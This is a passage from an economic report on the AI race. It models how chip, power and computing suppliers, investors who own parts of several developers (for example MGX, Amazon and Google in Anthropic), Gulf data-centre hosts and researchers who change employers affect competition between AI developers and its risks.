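In *Business as Usual*, Perlo-Freeman (2021) found no clear case of any of the eleven largest arms exporters of the decade to 2018 halting sales to a country when war broke out. Russia, France, Israel, Spain and the Netherlands were more likely to sell to a country in conflict, while conflict made no significant difference to sales by the other six. When exporters did hold back, the customer was usually a small, poor country that would have bought little anyway.

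### Supplier arbitrage

Supplier arbitrage is the profit a supplier makes by moving its supply between rivals who offer different terms, or by threatening to do so. Suppose a data-centre owner rents ten units of computing power to Alder for 100 each. Birch offers 120 per unit, and moving a unit to a new customer costs the owner 5. Alder must pay at least 115 per unit to keep the computing power, so the owner can earn an extra 150 by threatening to move it.

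A supplier's profit from favoring one rival grows with the value that rivals place on a lead. In the share contest with a prize of 100, Alder would pay a sole chip maker up to 19 to charge Birch double. If the companies believe the prize is 200, Alder would pay up to 39. Suppliers therefore gain when companies believe the winner will take a great deal, whether or not that is true.

A supplier's choice also depends on how easily it can change customers. If moving a unit cost the data-centre owner more than 20, Birch's offer would not threaten Alder. In the arms trade, Perlo-Freeman found that an established relationship was one of the best predictors of future sales, which suggests that suppliers do not move freely between customers. France's loans to Iraq gave France a reason to stay with Iraq. Some governments try to avoid such ties. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how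 South Korea, Singapore and India keep their options open between American and Chinese technology, partly by delaying commitments that would be hard to reverse.

Competition between suppliers weakens their bargaining position. When the Soviet Union stopped supplying Iraq at the start of the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq turned to China, France and Eastern Europe. Moscow resumed deliveries after six months, and the CIA presumed this was because the embargo had not increased Soviet influence. The CIA concluded that the suppliers together would provide whatever either side could pay for. By contrast, a country that depends on one or a few suppliers has more to lose if they cut it off, and Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, expects this to restrain its foreign policy.

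A supplier may also hold back because a catastrophe would harm it too. Suppose that v is 10, L is 6, and each company supplied adds some amount to the supplier's own expected loss from a catastrophe. The supplier stops selling once that amount exceeds 4 if it can charge for withholding, or 10 if it cannot. If another supplier would step in, even a large expected loss gives it no reason to hold back, since the danger is the same either way. *Trading Arms With the Enemy* (Malizard and Pietri, 2017) quotes a Slovak prime minister who made this argument about arms exports: "If we don't sell them, somebody else will".

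Malizard and Pietri find that a country may sell weapons to its enemy even when nobody else would. In their model, if both countries have ample resources, the seller replaces the weapons it sold and the buyer makes fewer of its own, so the balance of power stays the same. Both can gain from the sale if the seller makes better weapons than the buyer and also has a more productive civilian economy, where it uses the money it receives.

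*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) examines a technology that improves both civilian production and weapons. Sharing it with a less advanced country makes that country richer but also leads both countries to arm more. The leader is more likely to refuse to share it if the gap between them is large and conflict is likely. Patent data from 1995 to 2018 fit this account, with fewer transfers from leaders to laggards where there is conflict and a large gap. The main measure of conflict is sanctions, which can block transfers directly, but other measures give similar results. Selling finished chips is closer to Malizard and Pietri's case, while selling chipmaking equipment is closer to this one.

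Depending on one side for protection can also limit a supplier's sales to the other. According to the CIA, American pressure led Israel, Italy, South Korea and Spain to cut back their sales to Iran of weapons made under American licence. South Korea did so reluctantly, after it had sold more than $100 million of such munitions. The CIA expected the pressure to become less effective, because arms makers had spare capacity and would find any customer attractive.

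Fear of retaliation has a similar effect. The CIA thought Britain would keep major weapons from Iran to protect its relations with Oman and Saudi Arabia. If a supplier favours one AI company, a rival company could take its other business elsewhere, and the rival's government could restrict the supplier's trade. Either threat would deter the supplier only if it would lose more from the retaliation than it gains from the favoured customer.

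### Which parts economists have modelled for AI

Some economic models of AI include a supplier that makes strategic choices. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) studies a company that sells access to its AI models while competing with its customers' products. The company may give those customers slower or less reliable service than it gives its own product. This is profitable if the profit from the users it wins over exceeds the access fees it loses when customers leave. The incentive is stronger when a product's quality depends heavily on the underlying model, and weaker when customers can easily switch to another provider. Besanson also considers a provider that reserves its strongest model for chosen partners, a version prompted by Anthropic's April 2026 decision to make Claude Opus 4.7 available while restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview.

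*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models one provider serving two competing firms. In that model, subsidies for computing power help consumers only when the costs of computing and of preparing data are relatively low. Neither this model nor Besanson's includes a race to AGI or a shared hazard. Among the AI race models that Gan lists, Jensen and colleagues' work on the price of computing power comes closest to modeling suppliers, but it does not cover how a seller would choose between racers.

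The result on selling to both sides comes from work on the arms trade, and the result on paying a supplier to withhold comes from auction theory. The results on a supplier's exposure come from models of countries that choose between weapons and civilian goods. Applying any of these results to an AI race with a shared hazard is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is smallest for the idea that companies will pay to keep something from a rival, because economists already apply that idea to ordinary business competition. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) gives two examples that also matter in AI: inputs sold to competing firms, and highly qualified professionals whose potential employers compete.

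## Investors who own parts of several rival developers

Unlike an investor in only one AI company, an investor who owns equal parts of all of them has no reason to want a particular one to win, and loses money whenever they spend to beat one another. Economists call this overlapping ownership and have long suspected that it softens competition. In an AI race, that could mean slower and safer development. But these investors also provide much of the money that the companies spend on the race.

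### Counting a rival's profits

Suppose each company's managers maximise its own profit plus λ times the profit of every rival. A λ of 0 is ordinary competition, and a λ of 1 means that the companies behave as if they had a single owner. In the share contest, a company that loses the prize to a rival still counts λ of the rival's winnings, so winning matters only 1 − λ times as much as before. Its own effort costs as much as ever. With n equal companies, a prize of V and a cost of 1 per unit, each company's effort is

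(1 − λ) × V × (n − 1)/n².

If three companies compete for a prize of 90 and λ is 0, each exerts 20 units of effort and expects a profit of 10. If λ is 0.5, each exerts 10 units and expects a profit of 20. Their chances of winning are the same in both cases. The first two rows below show these cases, and the other two use the same method.

| Whose profits the companies count, at λ = 0.5 | Alder and Birch, effort of each | Cedar's effort | Total |
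|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All three companies' | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Alder's and Birch's, with Cedar outside | 14.7 | 22.0 | 51.4 |
| All three companies' and their chip maker's | 13.3 | 13.3 | 40 |

In the third row, Cedar has different owners and speeds up when Alder and Birch ease off. If danger comes only from the fastest company, this partial overlap in ownership makes the race slightly more dangerous. In the last row, the investor also owns part of a chip maker that keeps half of its revenue as profit. Some of what the companies spend then returns to the investor, so it has less reason to want restraint.

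Overlapping ownership also makes each company give more weight to the shared hazard. In the first example of this report, where racing exposed each company to an expected loss of 10, Alder got 60 if both companies were careful. If Alder raced alone, it got 75 and Birch got 25. If Alder gives Birch's payoff a weight of λ relative to its own, it compares 60 + 60λ with 75 + 25λ, and prefers to be careful once λ exceeds about 0.43. If Birch races, Alder still prefers to race unless λ reaches 1. A large enough overlap therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company still has to trust the other to be careful.

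But the investor's money can also make effort cheaper, which pushes effort back up. If an investment gives each company a λ of 0.05, effort falls by 5 per cent. If the same investment makes each unit of effort 5 per cent cheaper, effort returns to where it was, and any larger saving speeds up the race. An overlapping investor therefore slows the race only if λ reduces effort by more than the saving raises it.

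### How much weight an owner can create

*Common ownership, market power, and innovation* (Vives, 2020), a survey of the theory, gives a standard formula for λ, the weight that Alder puts on Birch's profits. The formula is a ratio of two sums. The numerator is each shareholder's control over Alder times its stake in Birch, added up over all shareholders. The denominator is the same sum with stakes in Alder in place of stakes in Birch.

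Suppose a fund owns 5 per cent of both Alder and Birch. A founder owns 20 per cent of Alder and none of Birch, and thousands of small shareholders own the rest. If control is proportional to share ownership, λ is 0.05² / (0.2² + 0.05²), or about 0.06. If the fund's shares carry no votes and it has no other influence, λ is 0.

The formula can also give implausibly high values. If the founder sold out to thousands more small shareholders, λ would rise almost to 1, because each small holder's squared stake is close to zero. Alder's managers would then serve a 5 per cent shareholder almost exclusively. The same problem may inflate estimates based on proportional control, such as one Vives reports that put the average λ among the 1,500 largest American firms at about 0.35 in 1985 and 0.70 in 2015.

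### Research that rivals can use

In the contest, a rival's progress can only hurt a developer. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, instead study firms whose research also helps their rivals. Each firm chooses how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers its production cost. A fraction β of that research, the spillover, also lowers its rivals' costs.

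A higher λ pulls research in two directions:

- A firm that counts its rivals' savings values research more. For a given level of output, the value of another unit of research is multiplied by 1 + λβ(n − 1). With three firms and both λ and β at 0.5, that is 1.5.
- A firm that cares about its rivals' profits also produces less, to keep prices up. It then has fewer units on which to save money, so research is worth less.

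With low spillovers, overlapping ownership reduces both research and output. With intermediate spillovers it raises research but still reduces output, and with high spillovers it can raise both. In the simplest version, with a straight-line demand curve and research costs that grow with the square of research, the boundary between low and intermediate spillovers is a β of 1/(n + 1), or 0.25 for three firms. Vives cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for spillovers among firms in general. At that level, common owners of three firms would speed up research.

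The two theories have different implications for AI because a rival's discovery takes away the prize in one and cuts costs in the other. An AI breakthrough can do both. An overlapping owner should want less research that only decides who wins and more research that every company can use. If safety findings spread more easily than methods for making AI more capable, such an owner would favour safety work. That is an extrapolation, since López and Vives did not model safety.

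### The dispute that began with airlines

The best-known evidence on overlapping ownership comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found that ticket prices on US routes rose when the airlines on a route came to have more owners in common. They measured common ownership by multiplying together the two market shares and λ for each pair of airlines, then adding up the results.

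This measure can change even when no investor trades any stock, because it also depends on market shares. If two airlines each have half of the market on a route and λ is 0.5 in both directions, it equals 0.25. If one airline's share shrinks to a tenth, it falls to 0.09. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the effects of ownership and market shares. The link with prices remained when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership data, but disappeared when they combined real ownership data with made-up market shares. They also found that the original result weakened under other assumptions about bankrupt airlines. At least one major carrier was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied.

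Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, who wrote the original study, replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022) that this test was faulty. If two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves, the test sets the departed airline's share to zero but keeps the other at half, so the supposedly fixed shares add up to only 50 per cent. They built an index that changes only when ownership does, and a rise of 0.1 in it went with fares about 0.6 to 0.85 per cent higher, depending on the regression. Dennis and colleagues answered in the same year with *A Surrebuttal*, whose title repeats that common ownership has no anti-competitive effects.

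The objection about departing airlines is arithmetically correct, so the critics' failure to find a link is weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter. The link that appears after the correction could still have other causes. Both sides' work has limited relevance to AI because it concerns fares in a mature industry, while an AI race is mostly about research. Vives reports a study of American companies from 1980 to 2010 in which firms that shared large owners produced more patents per dollar of research spending. This fits the theory of spillovers better than the theory of a contest.

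### Gulf investors

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, comes closest to the investor in the theory. Abu Dhabi launched it in 2024 with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX closed its first fund in mid-2026 with $49 billion in commitments. Much of this came from pension funds, other Gulf funds and large institutions, so Abu Dhabi is investing other people's money as well as its own.

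Other Gulf investors have made smaller or narrower bets. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) lists their American holdings. *中东土豪，扫货AI* (roughly, "Middle Eastern tycoons go shopping for AI"), published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu in 2026, covers their stakes in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of language models. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers Qatar's latest purchase. The amounts in the table include money from all investors in each round, and the Gulf fund's own share is usually undisclosed.

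| Investor | Holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI: joined a $20bn round, January 2026. Anthropic: co-led a $30bn round, February; joined a $65bn round, May; bought more in November. OpenAI: co-led a $122bn round, March | Varghese; Huxiu |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | MiniMax: $65m when it listed its shares | Huxiu |
| HUMAIN, owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | xAI: $3bn, February 2026, later exchanged for shares in SpaceX | Hancock |
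| Prosperity7, owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco | Zhipu: 213m yuan in 2024, for about 1.2% | Huxiu |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI: December 2024. Anthropic: the $65bn round, May 2026 | Hancock; Zawya |

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have each invested in both American and Chinese developers, but through separate funds. Neither Varghese nor Huxiu lists a Chinese developer among MGX's holdings, and the Abu Dhabi money in MiniMax came from a different fund. The Saudi money in Zhipu came from Aramco's fund, while HUMAIN invested in xAI. HUMAIN also built its Arabic language model on an open model from MiniMax, but that is a technical link and not an ownership stake.

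The Qatari holdings in the table are all in American companies. In July 2026 a private Qatari firm, Rawdat Capital, signed agreements with the Chinese investor Sinovation Ventures and the developer 01.AI, but these cover joint investment and selling 01.AI's products in the Gulf. It matters for the theory whether one country's funds coordinate, because a λ between American and Chinese developers requires someone who cares about the profits of both and can influence at least one of them.

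### Suppliers that own their customers

Companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers own much larger stakes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. By then Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6 per cent if it converted all the debt Anthropic owes it into shares.

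Google made part of its investment in Anthropic by buying non-voting shares at the listing, in a $26 billion sale to suppliers. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and the chip designer Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the shares, and that AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the rest. Microsoft had already committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

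Some suppliers are also lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes from Broadcom that pay for Anthropic's chips. The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic used the whole amount at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Such a loan saves the company cash now but increases its need for later growth.

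These suppliers also expect to earn money from Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. This arrangement resembles the last row of the contest table, where the owner gets back part of what the racers spend.

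### Does common ownership restrain these companies?

Anthropic probably gives almost no weight to rivals' profits. The shares of Amazon, Google and the other strategic partners carry no votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. MGX probably owns only a few per cent of Anthropic. At the closing price on the first day of trading, its unrealised gain was about $20 billion, which was between 1 and 2 per cent of Anthropic's market value.

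Google is a different case because it is a rival as well as a supplier and an owner. When it decides how hard to push its Gemini models, it has a reason to count 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's profits, while Anthropic has no such reason to count Google's. In a two-company share contest with a prize of 100, this lowers Google's effort from 25 units to 21.5 and leaves Anthropic's at almost 25. The total falls by only about 7 per cent, and Google's income from renting chips to Anthropic works against this effect.

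The investment terms reward growth. Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, but $30 billion of that depends on milestones, and Rijo reports that Google can tie this part to revenue targets. Neither Rijo nor Fortune describes any term that rewards Anthropic for slowing down. Earlier in this report, Alder raced to earn its next instalment even when it had no rivals, and a revenue target can have the same effect if faster research brings in more customers.

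An investor can influence a company without voting rights. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) found that some of the agreements gave the cloud company consultation rights, advance notice of important decisions, or exclusive or preferential treatment. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The rights, and how far the cloud companies used them, varied between partnerships.

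FTC staff also described circular spending, in which a developer must spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion, the developer spends $8 billion of that on the company's services, and providing them costs the company $4 billion. If the developer then fails, the investor loses $6 billion instead of $10 billion. An investor with less to lose can offer better terms, and cheaper capital speeds up a race.

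The agreements also let information flow from developers to their investors. According to the FTC staff, cloud partners could learn about a developer's models, methods, chip designs, finances and customers, and the two sides could place engineers in each other's companies. This could help a cloud company build competing products. It could also slow the race, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, because rivals cooperate more easily when they can quickly see who is racing in secret. An investor with good information about several developers could notice secret racing early. But it would have to tell the other developers, which could break confidentiality agreements and competition law, and it profits from staying quiet if its largest stake is in the secret racer.

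The FTC report covers three partnerships as they stood in 2024, before Anthropic's listing and most of the investments described here. Its staff did not study Gulf funds, and they did not judge whether any of the partnerships' terms were illegal or how those terms affected competition.

### Hedging or seeking influence

A fund that owns several rivals may only want to avoid picking the wrong one. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win, and a share of the winner will be worth 90 while shares of the others will be worth nothing. Putting all the money into one company returns 90 one time in three and nothing otherwise. Splitting it equally among the three always returns 30. A cautious investor would pay more for the split, so hedging can make capital cheaper for every company even if the investor has no influence over them.

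MGX's conduct fits this account fairly well. It bought stakes in three competing developers, and a spokesperson said it bought Anthropic shares repeatedly because the average price was attractive. Its directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI when they reviewed their holdings in October 2026. MGX also owns data-centre businesses, which earn money whichever developer wins. An investor with this portfolio has more reason to want the industry to grow large than to want it to slow down.

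The case that Gulf states seek influence rests mainly on who runs the funds and what their governments want. A national security adviser chairs MGX. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12 per cent of its national income by 2030, and the Emirates are aiming for 40 per cent by 2031. Huxiu describes Gulf investment as buying an entry ticket to the age of AI. A shareholding can bring meetings, goodwill and a better position in negotiations over data centres and chips, even if it brings no say over how fast a company develops its models. A fund can have both motives. One that seeks influence should be willing to overpay for shares that bring these benefits, but most of the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether MGX did.

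### Criticism of the developers

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic through MGX. The criticism holds even if MGX has no influence over Anthropic, because an authoritarian state still profits from the company's success.

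MGX has said that its money would support safety research as well as more computing power. A developer could also argue that refusing would achieve little while its rivals accept. In the earlier share contest example, where three companies have only 15 each in the bank, total spending is about 67 when all of them take outside money. If Alder alone refuses, the total is 62, and Alder's chance of winning falls from 33 to 24 per cent. The refusal slows the race a little but mostly hurts Alder's own chances, and whether it makes the race safer depends on how careful Alder is compared with the others. None of this addresses Biddle's complaint about consistency.

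Suppliers' investments have drawn a different criticism. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she led the agency, said that Amazon's and Google's stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners could put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) adds that people who own no AI shares would still bear some of the cost if AI companies' financing of one another collapsed.

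Listing its shares has also given Anthropic many new owners who have no special interest in its mission. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect this to test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. For now, the founders hold a majority of the votes, so they can resist shareholders who put commercial success first, as well as any who want the company to slow down.

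## Energy, chips and skilled people as supplies

A developer must turn investors' money into chips, electricity and researchers' time before it can train a model. These supplies differ from money, and from one another, in four ways that change the race.

| | Can it move? | Can two rivals use it at once? | Can outsiders watch it? | How fast can more appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital** | Within days | No, though one investor can fund several rivals | Partly, since many terms are secret | Quickly, while investors are confident |
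| **Chips** | Yes, and owners can also rent them out from afar | No | Easily at the factory, less easily after a sale | Over several years |
| **Energy** | Only as far as power lines reach | No | Large sites are visible from space | Over several years |
| **People** | Yes, if contracts and visas allow | A person has one employer, but both can use what that person knows | Employers are often public, but knowledge is not | Slowly, because training takes years |

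A developer also needs all of these supplies together. Suppose each unit of effort takes one unit of chips and one of power, and Alder has 45 units of chips but only 40 of power. More chips would not increase its effort, but another unit of power would add one unit of effort. The power company can therefore charge far more than usual until Alder has enough power to use all its chips and chips become scarce again.

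Energy and chips are both scarce in 2026. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids the real bottleneck. But in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Electricity and its hosts

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their combined projected capacity is about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand.

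Grids cannot grow as fast as developers plan to build data centres. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026) (roughly, "IEA sounds a demand alarm on energy"), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that if developers built everything they have planned, data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets now use at their peak. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in queues for a grid connection, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Better grid equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. Under flexible rules, a data centre might connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid is short.

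Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by burning gas on site. The IEA finds that they must install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, because a data centre's demand varies and its supply must not fail. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Only about a fifth of these on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building by spring 2026.

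A country with spare electricity can therefore charge more for a faster connection. Suppose Alder would wait three years for a connection at home but only one year in a Gulf state, and each year of delay costs it 10. It would pay the Gulf host up to 20 more than it would pay at home. If a second host made the same offer, competition would push that premium towards zero. If there were only one site, and Alder would lose another 6 if Birch got it, the host could charge Alder a premium of up to 26. This is the exclusive sale from the auction model described earlier, with electricity as the item sold. Fatih Birol, who heads the agency, similarly says in w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* that countries with secure, affordable and quick access to electricity will be "one step ahead".

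The host's position becomes stronger once the data centre exists. Suppose the finished site is worth 40 to Alder after it has paid the agreed charges, but Alder could recover only 10 by leaving. The host could then raise its charges by almost 30 without driving Alder away. Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 work on oil and mining companies abroad. AI hosts have a weakness that oil states did not, because chips go out of date within a few years and a host that raises its charges this way may not get the next generation.

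### The Gulf campuses

Abu Dhabi is building the largest of these sites. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. G42, a founding partner of MGX, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, and G42's American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings with 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, were complete by early December 2026.

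At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Running at 5 gigawatts all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or a little over 4 per cent of what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. Abu Dhabi is therefore a large host but far from a monopolist, and neighbouring Saudi Arabia is a competitor. HUMAIN plans more than 6 gigawatts there and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) (roughly, "Gulf data-centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war").

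A campus is also a target because it cannot move. In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map that they said showed where Stargate UAE is. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans to spread the later phases over several sites, put some of them underground and add air defences. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. The danger weakens the host's bargaining position, since a developer will pay less to save two years if it might lose the building.

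### Chips for investment and distance from China

The Emirates have energy and money but make no advanced chips. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 bargain gives them Nvidia chips and other American technology in return for agreeing to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The White House said at the time that the Emirates had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own.

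Before 2025, access to American technology already depended partly on reducing ties with China. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 had already said that it was removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese holdings. The chips have come in stages. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

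Suppose, as an invented example, that the campus is worth 60 to Abu Dhabi with American chips and 20 with Chinese ones. Abu Dhabi will then accept any American conditions that cost it less than 40, whether through investment abroad or lost business with China. If Chinese chips improved until the campus was worth 45 with them, Washington could demand at most 15. How much Washington can demand therefore depends on how far American chips stay ahead and on whether Chinese companies have chips to spare.

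Selling in stages helps to enforce the bargain. If Abu Dhabi received every chip at once, it could then return to Chinese partners and lose nothing. As long as it needs another licence next year, it has a reason to keep its word, provided the United States seems likely to grant that licence.

It is unclear how far the bargain has distanced Abu Dhabi from Chinese AI. Its stake in the Chinese developer MiniMax suggests that "AI ties" may not cover every financial investment. Whether Chinese developers can use the campus matters more for the race. If they cannot, the United States has gained nearly exclusive access to scarce electricity, partly in exchange for chips.

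### Rationing and price rises

A few companies control the supply of leading chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, among the bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years. The number of chips is therefore roughly fixed over a few months.

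In the share contest described earlier, three companies that compete for a prize of 100 each buy about 22 units of effort when a unit costs 1. Suppose the units are chips, and only 45 exist when the companies want 67. The seller can raise the price to about 1.48, which reduces demand to 45, or keep it at 1 and decide who gets the chips.

| How the seller divides 45 chips | Price | Chances of winning, per cent | Expected profits | Seller's revenue |
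|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the price | 1.48 | 33, 33, 33 | 11, 11, 11 | 67 |
| Rations equally | 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 18, 18, 18 | 45 |
| Gives Alder 25, the others 10 each | 1 | 56, 22, 22 | 31, 12, 12 | 45 |

The price rise takes money from all three companies and leaves their chances equal. Under rationing they keep more money, but their chances depend on the seller. In the last row, favourable treatment is worth about 12 to Alder, the difference between 31 and 18. A seller that doesn't want to raise its price openly could collect some of this in another form, such as shares in Alder or a promise to buy the next generation of chips.

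Fixed output also makes each chip more valuable in the race. If the factory can make one more chip for Alder, Alder's chance of winning rises by about 1.5 percentage points. If the chip comes out of Birch's or Cedar's allocation instead, the chance rises by 2.2 points, because a competitor also becomes weaker. With n equal rivals, the second figure is n/(n − 1) times the first, so with two rivals it is double. Even a chip that Alder takes and leaves idle raises its chance by almost 0.8 points. Alder would pay 0.7 for that chip but not 1, so cheap reservations can lead companies to hoard chips.

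The seller may also decide how many companies can race. Suppose training a leading model takes at least 20 chips. If the seller gives all three companies 15 each, none of them can train one. If it gives two of them 22 each, those two can race and Cedar, the third, cannot. Governments also ration chips through export controls, which smugglers try to evade.

While output is fixed, cheaper capital does not speed up this race. If investors halved the cost of capital for all three companies, the companies would bid the chip price up from 1.48 to 2.96 and still get 45 chips in total. The extra money would go to the chip maker, which might build more factories with it and speed up the race some years later. The chip maker's choice of customers doesn't change total effort either, but it does change how far ahead the leader is. If danger comes only from the fastest company, giving Alder 25 of the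 45 chips instead of 15 makes the race more dangerous.

Whether chips or power are scarcer also affects how much the Gulf campuses add to the race. If chips are scarcer, every chip in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in Texas, so the campuses change where computing happens and who controls it, but not the total amount. If American data centres have chips they lack the power to run, the campuses add to the world's total. The IEA reports delays in both chips and power, so the answer probably varies from month to month.

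Electricity limits progress less than chips do. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA, so a site with a fixed power supply can do far more each time its owner installs better chips and software. Total electricity consumption still rises because people use AI more and give it more demanding tasks.

### Researchers who change employers

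When a researcher or a chip moves from one company to its rival, the first company gets weaker and the second gets stronger. Suppose two rivals, Alder and Birch, each have 25 units of effort and compete for a prize of 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If Alder hires an outside researcher who adds one unit, its chance rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. If it hires an equally good researcher from Birch, its chance rises to 52 per cent, because Birch also loses a unit. Alder should therefore be willing to pay up to about twice as much for Birch's researcher.

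The researcher also brings knowledge, which Birch keeps too. If that knowledge adds another two units to Alder's effort, Alder's chance rises to almost 54 per cent, and hiring the researcher is worth nearly four times as much as hiring the outsider. Total effort also rises from 50 units to 52, whereas taking a chip from a rival leaves it unchanged.

When a researcher moves between rivals, the effect on the lead depends on the direction of the move. Suppose Alder is eight months ahead, and six of those months come from a training method that Birch has not yet found. If Birch hires someone who knows the method and can make it work in one month, the lead falls to three months. If Alder hires from Birch, it gains a good researcher but may learn little, because it is already ahead. Free movement therefore tends to narrow the gap between rivals, unless the leader can outbid everyone.

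Contracts can slow the movement of staff between rivals. California, where most of the American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain enforces them within limits, and in 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff there from joining competitors for up to a year. Much of what a person knows about a fast-moving field can go out of date in that time.

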